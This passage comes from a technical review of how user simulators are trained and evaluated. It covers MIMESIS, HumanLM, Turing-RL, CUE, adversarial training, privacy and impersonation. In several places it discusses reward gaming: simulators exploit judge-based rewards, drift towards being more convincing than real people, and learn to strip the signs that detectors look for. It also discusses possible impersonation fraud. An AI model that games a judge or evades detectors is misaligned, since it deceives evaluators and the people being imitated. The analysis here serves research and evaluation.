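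Gemini wrote the training evaluations, decided which real messages were critiques, and judged the simulated ones, so Naous and colleagues also tested the simulators against human ratings. They used the ratings people gave in 909 conversations from SimulatorArena, a study of maths tutoring and document writing. The simulators trained with evaluations had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with these ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes, although the difference at 27B could easily be chance. The simulators' ratings were informative enough that the researchers also used them as rewards for training an assistant, but a correlation of 0.4 still leaves a lot of disagreement with real users.

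Gemini's method also limits what the thoughts can contain. Its instructions define a critique as explicit pushback in the user's message, so the disappointed traveller who politely asks for a breakdown would count as neutral. Because the thoughts explain what the user did next, they can easily miss a feeling that didn't show in the next message. In one example, the simulator's thought is supposed to be in the first person but begins, "The user is reporting a JSON parsing error". It reads like an annotator's description of the message the simulator is about to write.

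### Thoughts that users reported

Jin and colleagues asked people to record their thoughts while chatting with a language model. They recruited 1,058 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave each of them one of 20 models without saying which. Participants chose two everyday tasks of their own and spent up to ten minutes on each. As they chatted, they recorded their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies in notes hidden from the model. The resulting dataset, ThoughtTrace, contains 2,155 conversations and 10,174 thoughts.

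A participant can report a feeling that doesn't show in their next message, whereas Gemini could only have guessed at it. Jin and colleagues found that leading language models had difficulty inferring the thoughts from the conversations. Giving a model the thoughts as well as the messages improved its predictions of users' behaviour by 41.7% in relative terms, which is good evidence that the thoughts contain information the messages don't.

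These reports may be unreliable because people don't always know why they did something, and having to write down a reaction may make them more critical than usual. Most participants were frequent AI users, and 18- to 34-year-olds and graduates were overrepresented. Their conversations were longer than most, with a median of eight turns compared with two in WildChat. ThoughtTrace also has few thoughts; Gemini wrote more than 20 times as many evaluations.

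### A larger corpus and a benchmark

UserLM-8B was trained only on people's conversations with ChatGPT. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 public datasets, including Reddit discussions, film dialogue, online shopping and psychology experiments as well as chats with AI. The collection has 21.4 million interactions and about 10 billion tokens.

Many of these sources don't record who is speaking or why, so a language model wrote a short description of the speaker's role, goal and style for each conversation. Each description was based on only the first 60% of the turns so that it wouldn't give away how the conversation ends, as UserLM-8B's intents can. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model without the descriptions, its perplexity was 13% higher.

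Training on the corpus made Qwen3 models write more like people. Their messages became about as short as human ones, and they used far fewer headings, bullet points and stock openings such as "Of course!". Zhou and colleagues found that starting from a base model rather than a chat model made little difference to perplexity, which conflicts with the results for UserLM-8B. One possible reason is that 10 billion tokens is enough data to overwrite most of a chat model's habits.

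The project also includes a benchmark, the SOUL-Index, which averages scores on 23 tasks in five areas: conversation, social skills, reasoning about what others know and believe, role-play, and predicting people's judgements and preferences. Some tasks have a correct answer, while an LLM judge scores others. The project's simulator, OSIM-8B, scored 64.6 after further training on these kinds of tasks, compared with 65.5 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65.2 for GPT-5.5.

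### How Meta trained MIMESIS

MIMESIS, which Phan and colleagues at Meta presented in October 2026, combines OdysSim's data with the thoughts from ThoughtTrace and adds training in simulating difficult users. Its two models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, are based on Qwen3.5.

The models first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples from the OdysSim corpus. This made them more like users. But Qwen3.5 normally reasons in private before it answers, and the examples contained no reasoning, so the models also learned to skip it. On Mistakes, one of the SOUL-Index's role-play tasks, the 9B model's score fell from 60.7 to 25.7, and its reasoning shrank from a median of 540 words to 56.

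The researchers then fine-tuned the models on ThoughtTrace, training them to write a private thought, based on what the participant had reported, followed by the message the participant sent. The fully trained 9B model, which went through this stage, wrote a median of 583 words of reasoning and scored 63.0 on Mistakes, compared with one word and 36.0 for the version trained with reinforcement learning but no thoughts. This stage took 45 minutes, compared with nearly five days for the first, so it may have done more to restore reasoning than to teach the models what people think. Phan and colleagues did not try model-written thoughts at this stage, so their results don't show that human thoughts work better.

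The last stage was reinforcement learning. The models practised all 23 SOUL-Index tasks and a new one in which they played difficult customers. To define "difficult", the researchers had GPT-5.6 search ThoughtTrace for uncooperative behaviour and group it into 13 categories. The most common was judging an answer by a standard the user had never stated (285 cases), followed by adding requirements after the assistant had made progress (94) and failing to answer a clarifying question (78). Other categories include insisting on something impossible, contradicting oneself, and belittling the assistant. The participants' thoughts were especially useful for finding unstated standards, since these don't appear in the request.

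In each practice conversation, the simulator received a customer-service scenario and one of the 13 behaviours, and then talked to a support agent for up to eight turns. In a third of the scenarios there was no special behaviour, so that the simulator would not become difficult all the time. A judge scored the conversation on four points: whether the behaviour appeared (e), whether it came at a suitable moment (p), whether the messages sounded natural (n), and whether the simulator respected the facts of the scenario (c). The reward was

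r = (2.0e + 1.5p + 1.0n + 0.5c) / 5

For example, a simulated customer who shifts the goalposts convincingly (e = 0.9) but a little early (p = 0.6), in natural language (n = 1.0) and with the facts right (c = 1.0), gets a reward of (1.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.84. If the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out, with a phrase like "as a frustrated customer, I will now", the reward is halved to 0.42. The 9B model did this in 41% of its first attempts but had largely stopped after 50 of the 500 training steps.

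On scenarios not used in training, the average reward rose from 0.647 to 0.875 for the 9B model and from 0.572 to 0.839 for the 4B model. Most of the gain came from higher scores for showing the behaviour and timing it well. The score for respecting the facts hardly changed, and it has so little weight in the reward formula that a simulator could ignore the facts completely and still get a reward of 0.9. In the scenarios with no special behaviour, both models still scored at least 0.98 for cooperation.

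A higher reward shows only that the judge detected more of the behavior it scores, so Phan and colleagues also trained a version without the difficult-customer task and compared the two on other tests. Including the task raised the 9B model's match with real conversations on RealUserSim from 92.3 to 94.0, and its score on τ-USI, which compares simulated customers with real ones on τ-bench, from 73.9 to 80.2. On SimulatorArena, a judge tried to distinguish simulated and human conversations. The task lowered the judge's accuracy from 41.0 to 38.7 points above the 50% expected by chance, so it was still right about 89% of the time.

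### MIMESIS against frontier models

Phan and colleagues ran the SOUL-Index on MIMESIS and on several other models:

| Model | Overall | Conversation | Social skills | Others' beliefs | Role-play | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 65.7 | 75.1 | 66.4 | 86.2 | 61.1 | 69.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.9 | 57.4 | 70.4 | 82.0 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.1 | 56.7 | 70.9 | 86.1 | 62.3 | 68.3 |
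| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.5 | 56.0 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 57.3 | 68.7 |
| OSIM-8B | 58.8 | 60.0 | 39.1 | 74.5 | 54.9 | 68.7 |

MIMESIS-9B has the highest overall score because of its large lead in conversation, the area closest to playing a user. But it had an advantage because it was trained on these kinds of tasks during reinforcement learning, and the frontier models were not. GPT-5.5 also judged both the training and the test, so MIMESIS had 500 training steps in which to learn to produce outputs that GPT-5.5 scores highly.

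The scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the benchmark. OSIM-8B scored 64.6 in its developers' own test but 58.8 here. On the social-skills task, Zhou and colleagues scored GPT-5.5 at 31.9 and OSIM-8B at 49.2, while Phan and colleagues scored them at 70.9 and 39.1, reversing their order. Much of the change may come from the judge, which was GPT-5 nano by default in the first test and GPT-5.5 in the second. Given differences this large, a lead of 0.8 points over Claude Opus 5 means little. OSIM-8B scored 80.4 and MIMESIS-9B 80.2 on τ-USI, which neither model was trained on.

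### The privacy of people in the logs

People paste CVs, medical questions and private emails into chat windows. Fine-tuning on these chats makes a model more likely to write exactly what these people wrote, so it may later repeat some of it. Giving the simulator an intent could make this more likely. If the intent is to get help with a cover letter, the simulator has to produce a cover letter, and it may draw on a real one from the training data, including the name and address.

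Zhou and colleagues removed conversations that contained personally identifiable information from the OdysSim corpus. They also removed near-duplicates, since a model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. Neither step guarantees privacy, because automatic filters miss some personal details and a rare combination of job, town and illness can identify someone without a name. UserLM-8B's developers also removed duplicates, mainly to improve data quality. Their ethics statement discusses toxic output and the difficulty of detecting the model's text, but not the possibility that the model repeats what users wrote.

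Reported thoughts are even more sensitive because they include things that people chose not to tell the assistant. ThoughtTrace's participants gave informed consent, had the right to withdraw, and were promised anonymity. But the dataset also records each person's age, gender, education and occupation, which together could help identify them. Withdrawal is also hard to honour once others have used the data. For example, deleting a conversation from ThoughtTrace does not remove it from MIMESIS, which has already trained on it.

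A company that trains a simulator on its own customers' chats takes on the same risks, often with more sensitive data, such as order histories and addresses. It can replace names and account numbers with invented ones before training. After training, it can also generate many messages with the model and search them for long passages that match the logs.

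## Rewarding a simulator for matching or passing as a particular person

Supervised fine-tuning treats the message a person sent as the only right answer. In an example from *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), someone asks an assistant where rain comes from. The assistant explains and offers to say more about the water cycle, and the person writes, "is it safe to drink the rain". The same person could easily have written "yes" or "how long does that take", or changed the subject, but the log contains only the reply they sent.

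This problem is worse when the simulator has to imitate one particular person, because there may be only a few dozen messages to learn from. Researchers have tried rewarding the simulator for writing something similar to the person's real reply, for assigning the real reply a high probability, and for writing something a judge can't tell from the real reply.

A hypothetical example makes these rewards easier to compare. Suppose that when an assistant offers to say more, a person accepts 60% of the time and changes the subject the other 40%. A faithful simulator would do the same. Let q be the fraction of offers the simulator accepts.

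### Matching the reply, or the state behind it

Suppose the reward is 1 when the simulator makes the same move as the person did and 0 otherwise. The average reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. A simulator that always accepts earns 0.6, while one that accepts six times in ten, like the real person, earns only 0.52. Rewarding similarity therefore favours a person's most common behaviour and discourages the rest.

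There is also the question of what counts as similar. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanLM*, point out that someone can express the same disagreement as "bad idea" or as a sarcastic compliment. A model that imitates the wording may pick up the person's emojis and still take the wrong side. Their LLM judge therefore compares the content of the two replies. In the version of its instructions that Wang and colleagues reprint, the judge lists one to three key points in the real reply, scores how well the simulated reply matches each one, and averages the scores to get C. It then subtracts a penalty P for unsupported or conflicting content:

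score = max(0, C − P)

If the matches are 1.0, 0.5 and 0, C is 0.5, and a penalty of 0.2 leaves a score of 0.3.

A single score like this gives the simulator little guidance. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a person comments on news of a wildfire with sympathy for the victims, disagreement with the government's policy, and sarcasm. If three simulated replies each got a different one of these right, they could all score about the same, and the simulator would learn almost nothing from them under GRPO.

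During HumanLM's training, the model sometimes writes a whole reply and sometimes describes the person's state on one dimension, such as "empathy towards victims" for emotion. Wu and colleagues chose six of these "state dimensions" based on work in psychology and linguistics: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication. The judge scores each description by how well it fits the real reply. It compares all the sampled descriptions at once, because if it saw them separately it might give full marks to both "direct, without explanation" and a more accurate description that mentions the real reply's sarcasm. When the trained model simulates someone, it reasons about these states and then writes the reply.

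These states are inferences from the text, so they can miss what a person felt but didn't express. The thoughts that Gemini wrote for Naous and colleagues have the same limitation.

To test the method, Wu and colleagues built Humanual, a benchmark with 216,000 replies by 26,000 people. It covers comments on news videos, book reviews, opinions on Reddit, comments on political blogs, emails, and chats with AI. They trained several versions of Qwen3-8B and scored them out of 100 with a different judge from the one used in training:

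| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.5 |
| GRPO, rewarding similar replies | 10.3 |
| The same, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM | 13.2 |

HumanLM beat the best alternative on all six datasets, by an average of 16.3% in relative terms. The smallest gain was on chats with AI, where it scored 6.1 and ordinary GRPO scored 5.8. HumanLM had no user profiles for these chats, because the data did not identify people reliably. UserLM-8B scored 2.5 on the same chats, while the untrained Qwen model scored 3.9.

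Fine-tuning made the model worse on this benchmark, though it made UserLM-8B's messages much more like human ones. Wu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models captured people's tone but often took the opposite side from them and wrote too much. The benchmark also favours models trained on a similar score, as HumanLM and the two GRPO versions were.

All the scores are low, partly because a plausible reply that makes different points from the real one gets almost no credit. A second attempt by the same person would lose marks for the same reason. Without knowing what that attempt would score, it is hard to say how much simulators could still improve.

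Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to judge simulations of themselves. Participants answered questions about their values and how they communicate, then wrote a reply to a Reddit post. Each participant compared their reply with three simulated ones. They judged HumanLM's the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the untrained model and 27.9% for the GRPO model, both with reasoning. People know better than any outside judge what they meant, so this is stronger evidence than the benchmark. But three equally good models would each have been chosen about a third of the time, so the advantage is modest.

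### Making the real reply more probable

Log-probability rewards the simulator according to how probable it considered the reply that the person sent. For the invented person, the average reward is

0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is highest when q is 0.6, the person's true rate. A simulator that always accepted would give a change of subject a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Having only one reply per situation is therefore not fatal to this approach. Given enough similar situations, the model can learn how often each kind of reply occurs. The difficulty is that one person's history may contain only a few such situations.

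Ordinary fine-tuning already maximises the log-probability of the real reply, but it doesn't train the model to reason first unless someone supplies the reasoning. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (January 2026), Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman had the model produce its own thoughts and rewarded those that helped it predict the real reply. They treat the thought as a latent variable, meaning that the model uses it but the data don't record it.

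Let x be the conversation so far, z a thought and y the real reply. The probability of the reply is an average over all the thoughts the model might have:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

The model can't try every possible thought, and maximising the logarithm of this average directly is unstable. Jensen's inequality offers a way round this. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

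log p(y | x) = log E_z[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E_z[log p(y | x, z)]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity of interest, and it is easy to estimate by sampling thoughts. Suppose the model has two equally likely thoughts, and the real reply has a probability of 0.4 after one and 0.1 after the other. The overall probability is 0.25, with a logarithm of −1.39. The average of the two logarithms is (−0.92 − 2.30) / 2 = −1.61, which is lower, as the inequality requires. Raising the bound to −1.2 would guarantee that the true value is at least −1.2.

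To maximise the bound, the model needs its gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters. The parameters affect both which thoughts the model has and how it replies after them, so the product rule gives two terms:

E_z[∇ log p(y | x, z)] + E_z[(log p(y | x, z) − b) ∇ log p(z | x)]

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the real reply, with the thought as extra context. The second makes a thought more likely if it helped predict the reply better than the baseline b, which is based on the 16 thoughts sampled for the same conversation. In the two-thought example, b is −1.61, so the helpful thought gets a weight of +0.69 and the other gets −0.69.

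Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that people wrote for research. Two annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

| Model | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −3.56 | 36.50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
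| Latent reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

If the log-probabilities are averages per token, as is usual, latent reasoning made each token of the real reply about 1.6 times as probable as fine-tuning did. The win rates say much less about the value of reasoning, since 2.5 points is only five of the 200 judgments. (Versions that learned from an LLM judge's scores won no comparisons at all.)

One example, in which a mother talks to her sick child, suggests what the thoughts may contribute. In the real reply, she says she had better take the child to the doctor. The fine-tuned model has her say, "Maybe you should go to the doctor", as if the child could go alone. The model with latent reasoning comes closer to the real reply, with the mother offering to call the doctor and stay at home.

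The speakers in DailyDialog are anonymous, so the experiment shows how to simulate people in general. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the same objective would work for an individual, given enough of that person's conversations. The generated thoughts don't have to resemble the person's own, because the reward depends only on whether they help predict the person's words.

### Passing a comparison with the real reply

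In June 2026, Wang and colleagues proposed Turing-RL, a method whose reward doesn't require the simulator to reproduce the real reply. It is named after Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. An LLM judge receives some of a person's past messages, the current conversation, and two replies in random order, one real and one from the simulator. It rates the pair on a seven-point scale from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) through 4 (can't tell) to 7 (the simulated reply is definitely the human one).

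The judge gives each reply up to one point for responding to something plausible in the conversation, one for having a goal that fits the person, and one for style. It then subtracts penalties for faults such as copying old messages or sounding like an assistant. In the rain example, the simulator wrote, "What is the water cycle?" These are the judge's scores:

| Reply | Target | Goal | Style | Total |
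|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is it safe to drink the rain" (real) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| "What is the water cycle?" (simulated) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The simulated reply lost mostly on style, because this person usually writes in lower case and often leaves out question marks. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 3 on the seven-point scale, which means the real reply is somewhat more likely to be the human one.

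The score s becomes the Turing reward r:

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

| Judge's score s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The simulated reply about the water cycle therefore earns 0.33. The formula caps the score at 5, so a 7 earns no more than a 5. One of the two replies is always real, so any score above 4 means the judge leaned towards the wrong one. Without the cap, the simulator would earn the most by making the judge confidently wrong, which could encourage it to exaggerate whatever the judge associates with that person.

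For the invented person, accepting the offer and changing the subject are both in character. An ideal judge would give either reply about a 4 on average, so the simulator would not lose points for choosing the one that isn't in the log. But these scores would not train it to accept exactly six times in ten. If the judge scored acceptance even slightly higher, the simulator would get the highest reward by always accepting.

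Training also subtracts a penalty when a reply is much shorter or longer than the real one. In chats, replies between 0.6 and 1.4 times the real length receive no penalty. A 6-word reply in place of a 20-word one is 0.3 times the real length, half the minimum, and receives a penalty of 0.2. The penalty brings back a little of the matching that the Turing reward was meant to avoid, since the one real reply sets the acceptable length.

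Wang and colleagues trained separate simulators for chats and Reddit discussions, using data from 1,288 people in the PRISM collection and 1,282 Reddit users. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on real replies, each preceded by model-written reasoning, and then used GRPO with four sampled replies at a time. The judge was a much larger Qwen model with fixed parameters. They tested the simulators on people who were not in the training data, and the Reddit test also used two forums not used in training.

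Turing-RL's replies were the hardest for an LLM judge to tell from real ones. The comparison included the fine-tuned model that Turing-RL started from and two versions trained with different rewards. Sim-RL's reward was similarity to the real reply, and Logprob-RL's was the real reply's log-probability. It also included GPT-5 and two Qwen models, prompted without further training.

They then recruited 360 people for a similar test. Each participant read the past messages of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies that person had written. Participants also had to answer at least 75% of the questions about what they had read correctly. Every combination of simulator and dataset received 600 judgments, covering 100 users. This is how often participants chose the simulated reply; the figures marked "about" come from the differences that Wang and colleagues report:

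| Data | Fine-tuned only | Sim-RL | Turing-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | about 50% | about 50% | 57% |
| Reddit | about 41% | about 52% | 50% |

On Reddit, Turing-RL clearly improved on fine-tuning but did no better than Sim-RL. Wang and colleagues did not include Logprob-RL in this test, so there is no human evidence on whether the Turing reward works better than log-probability.

### When raters prefer the simulated reply

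If people couldn't distinguish simulated replies from real ones, they would choose each half the time. In chat, participants mistook the simulated reply for the real one 57% of the time, with a margin of error of five points. The result is probably not just chance, which suggests that participants were responding to some difference between the replies.

By this standard, the fine-tuned chat model and Sim-RL, both at about 50%, were closer to indistinguishable than Turing-RL. A higher win rate is better only up to 50%. Above that, the simulator is more convincing than the person it imitates, and being more convincing is a different goal from fidelity.

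The question that participants answered may explain the result. They had to decide, from the user's past messages, which reply the user was more likely to have written, so they would naturally look for the more typical one. But real people sometimes write things that are unusual for them. Someone who usually types in lower case may use a capital letter, or ask about something unrelated. When the real reply is unusual in this way, a simulator that always produces a typical message will sometimes win the comparison.

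The reward may encourage this too. A score of 5 earns 0.67 and a score of 4 earns 0.50, so even with the cap, the simulator earns more for being slightly more convincing than the person. A reward that peaked at 4 would remove that incentive, but it would be noisy because even two genuine messages from the same person would not always tie.

A simulator that makes everyone a little too typical could affect an agent test, because the agent would face fewer unexpected questions and changes of mind. The win rate doesn't measure this, because participants saw only one simulated reply per user. A better check would be to sample many replies for each person and compare their variety with that of the person's real messages.

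A result of 50% also doesn't prove that a simulator is indistinguishable, because the participants may not have noticed the differences. Wang and colleagues compared them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was generally better at finding the real reply. It did about as badly as people only with Turing-RL on chat. So the Reddit replies that people couldn't tell from real ones still contained clues that a model could find.

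### Describing the person to the model

These simulators need some description of the person they imitate. The simplest is the person's past messages, which Wang and colleagues put directly in the prompt. They use two to four conversations for each PRISM user and two to six threads for each Reddit user, none of which overlap with the replies the simulator has to predict.

They also add an induced persona, a short first-person description that another model writes after reading the same messages. It has five parts: the user's recurring preferences, verbal quirks, way of expressing themselves, usual length, and background. The model is told not to quote the messages, guess at demographics, or include passing moods and one-off opinions, and it writes "unknown" where there isn't enough evidence. The manuals in RealUserSim, by contrast, include examples from the person's messages. Leaving out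 examples makes copying less likely, but it also gives the simulator less information about how strongly to express each habit.

HumanLM's profiles contain similar kinds of information. For most of the benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them from up to 20 of a person's earliest replies, and the test used later posts. Testing on later posts is closer to how a developer would use such a simulator, since the aim is usually to predict how someone will react to something new.

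Wang and colleagues tested Turing-RL using only the history, only the persona, and both. The choice made little difference to how human the replies seemed to the judge. But with only the persona, the replies were less similar to what the person had actually written, and on Reddit they were also less specific to the user and the conversation. Using a larger model to write the persona did not reliably help.

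A simulator can pass as a particular person without much information about what that person would say, because a few notes on punctuation, length and tone are enough to convince the judge. This is a serious limitation if a developer wants to know what the person would choose.

### Turning a conversation into a vector

A learned embedding describes a person's behaviour more compactly, as a vector of numbers, and similar behaviour produces similar vectors. Kantharuban and Mueller introduced this approach in October 2026 with CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings). An encoder converts a whole conversation into a vector, and a small language model turns the vector into written instructions about behaviour and style. CUE adds these instructions to the usual simulator prompt, along with eight example messages from similar conversations in its training data. The simulator needs no further training, so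 it can be any model that follows instructions.

CUE learned from about 170,000 conversations, including customer service, role-play and chats with AI. For each one, a language model compared the real user's messages with what four simulators would have written, to find what simulators generally get wrong, and with other people's conversations, to find what was distinctive about that user. It then wrote commands describing the differences. Training also pushed the encoder to produce a similar vector when the topic changed but the behaviour didn't, so that the vector would describe the user more than the task.

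CUE can also generate new users with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The model produces new vectors like the ones in the training set, so a developer can test an agent with many different simulated customers without having a conversation from each one.

Kantharuban and Mueller tested CUE on the τ²-bench conversations that they also used for Persona Policies and RealUserSim. They had it either replay the users in those conversations or invent new ones. This is how far the agent's success rate was from its rate with people, in percentage points:

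| Simulator model | No persona | CUE, replaying users | CUE, inventing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 | 12 |

CUE helped considerably with Gemini, made almost no difference with GPT, and made the results much worse with Llama. It was more accurate than Persona Policies and RealUserSim in most cases, although RealUserSim did better with GPT on new users. The benefit of a persona thus seems to depend on the model that plays it.

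Kantharuban and Mueller also tried giving each simulator the vector from someone else's conversation. They measured how similar the writing style was to the original user's, and used RealUserSim's judge to measure how well the behaviour matched. With Gemini as the simulator:

| Persona | Style similarity | Behaviour match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| From another conversation | 0.20 | 0.21 |
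| From the right conversation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

Any human persona produced most of the improvement in style, but behaviour improved only with the correct persona, so the vectors contain information about the individual user.

CUE also worked on tasks unlike most of its training data. In SimulatorArena's writing task, a user and an assistant write a document together, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. When GPT-5.4 Mini simulated the user, the document's rating differed from that of the corresponding human's document by an average of 2.2 points with CUE and 5.8 with RealUserSim. Ratings of documents by two people doing the same task differed by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

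The replay results are easier to achieve than predictions about the future, because the encoder has already processed the conversation that the simulator must reproduce. The encoder may retain information about the task or how it ended, despite training meant to prevent this. Kantharuban and Mueller note that they have not shown that CUE can predict what the same person will do in another conversation. Wang and colleagues' test was harder in this respect, because their simulators had to write replies in unseen conversations.

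### Testing systems that adapt to a person

A personalised assistant should treat people differently, for example by learning that one person wants short answers and another wants to see the reasoning. A generic simulated user is not much use for testing this, because it has no stable preferences to discover. A developer could instead build simulators of a hundred people from their past conversations, let the assistant talk to each simulator several times, and check whether it adapts to that person's preferences.

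Such a test needs simulators that react as the particular person would. If a simulator has learned someone's punctuation but not their tastes, it may approve of an answer that the real person would dislike. The assistant would then get credit for adapting to a preference the person doesn't have. HumanLM is the most relevant of these methods, because its reward includes what a person values and whether they agree. The Turing reward is less useful here, because a convincing reply can express the wrong preference.

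Kantharuban and Mueller's swap is a useful check, in which the developer gives each simulator another person's history and sees whether its predictions get worse. If they don't, the simulator is not using what makes the person different, and the test can't measure personalisation. The check should ideally use later conversations, as HumanLM's benchmark mostly does, so that the simulator can't benefit from having seen the answers.

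These simulators may also need more training before they can play customers with a task to complete. In one test, a user asks a booking agent about a ride, and the agent says it has found one. The real person then asks when the car will arrive. Turing-RL, which was trained on open-ended chats, writes, "Great. What's the pickup address?" This sounds natural, but a customer would usually give the agent that address. Wang and colleagues did not train on such tasks, and they say that using their simulators to improve personalised assistants is future work.

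### The risk of impersonation

Someone could also use a simulator that can pass as a particular person to deceive people who know that person. Wang and colleagues warn that such a simulator could be used to fabricate messages from real people or commit large-scale fraud. Turing-RL works for people who were not in its training data, so an impersonator would need only a few of a victim's past conversations, not a new model for each victim. Many people have posted far more than that in public. The model is also small enough to run on a single graphics card.

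The experiments don't show how well such a fraud would work. Participants judged single messages from strangers after reading conversation histories that averaged about 1,100 words for chat and 1,300 for Reddit, and the strangers had written only part of those histories. A friend or colleague would know things that aren't in those messages and could ask about them. But a scam may need only one convincing message, and the victim may have no reason to look closely.

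Wang and colleagues recommend watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in generated text, and better detectors of AI writing. Watermarking does little to stop someone who runs their own copy of the model and turns the watermark off. Detection is also likely to get harder, since the Turing reward trains the simulator to remove the signs a judge would look for. Controlling access to the trained models and the message histories may be more effective.

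Consent is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues used public data and data from people who had agreed to take part in research, and say their simulators are not meant to reproduce identifiable individuals. But someone who posts on Reddit has not necessarily agreed to let a model imitate them. HumanLM's benchmark also includes public comments, as well as emails from the energy company Enron. Wu and colleagues removed identifying information, but people may still recognise someone they know from a simulator that reproduces that person's opinions and way of writing. A company testing a personalised assistant could avoid much of this problem by asking customers for permission and deleting their histories and personas after the test.

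## Training against a classifier that learns to spot simulated users

The judge behind the Turing reward evaluates only one pair of replies at a time, so it can't correct a simulator that behaves in typical ways too often. A discriminator can correct this problem because it learns from a large sample of the simulator's output. In adversarial training, the developer trains the simulator to fool the discriminator and keeps retraining the discriminator as the simulator changes.

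### The original game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method, mainly for images. They compare it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. One model, the generator, produces samples. The other, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a sample x is real. The discriminator's training maximises

E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

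and the generator's training minimises it.

Let p(x) be how often x occurs in the real data and q(x) how often the generator produces it. For any one x, the discriminator's objective is p log D + q log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p/D = q/(1 − D), so the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The invented person from the previous section accepts an assistant's offer 60% of the time and changes the subject the other 40%. If the simulator accepts 90% of the time and changes the subject the other 10%, D is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.9) = 0.40 for accepting and 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.80 for changing the subject.

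| Simulator accepts | D for accepting | D for changing the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.36 |

When D is the reward, the simulator gets a higher reward for whatever it does too rarely, and this incentive disappears at 60%, the person's true rate. Goodfellow and colleagues prove more generally that, against the best discriminator, the generator's loss is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

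The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every small change to the generator. In practice, developers alternate between training the two, and the generator can collapse to a few outputs if it trains too long against an unchanged discriminator. If the scores of 0.40 and 0.80 in the table's first row stayed fixed, a simulator would do best by changing the subject every time.

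### From images to conversations

An image generator can learn directly from the discriminator's error, because a slightly different pixel gives a slightly different score. Words don't change by small amounts, so *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) used reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's probability that a person had written a reply as the reward. Training was fragile because once the model got worse and the discriminator rejected everything, the reward no longer showed what a good reply looked like. The researchers kept training stable by also having the model learn from real replies throughout.

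Human judges preferred the resulting model's single replies to an earlier system's in 62% of comparisons and preferred the earlier system's in 18%. But a separately trained classifier could still tell the model's replies from human ones about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues also warn that a bad classifier makes any model look good, since random guessing is wrong half the time.

*DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a simulated user of a mental health chatbot. After each user message, the discriminator updates its estimate of the probability that the user is real, and the message's reward is the change in the log-odds. If a message lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its reward is log(0.2/0.8) − log(0.5/0.5) = −1.39. For the two worst messages in a conversation, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and training then makes the best alternative more probable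 than the worst. Each round begins with a new discriminator, which learns only from the latest simulator.

After three rounds, new discriminators were much less accurate at spotting the simulator. The simulator also became more useful for testing. Across 14 versions of the chatbot, the correlation between problem rates with simulated and real users rose from 0.53 after fine-tuning to 0.82 after two rounds, then slipped to 0.78 after the third. These figures are rough because they are based on only 14 versions.

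### How UserLM-2.0 learned

Gul, Laban and colleagues presented UserLM-2.0, the successor to Microsoft's UserLM-8B, in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (October 2026). They wanted a simulator that conveys the whole task intent, as prompted models usually do, and keeps the style that fine-tuned models learn from chat logs.

They first fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on a newer, larger release of WildChat. They removed templates and conversations with only one user message, which left 199,249 of about 3.2 million conversations. They then trained the fine-tuned model, UserLM-2.0-SFT, by reinforcement learning with GRPO. In each of 156 steps, the simulator held eight conversations for each of 64 intents, with Qwen3.5-9B as the assistant.

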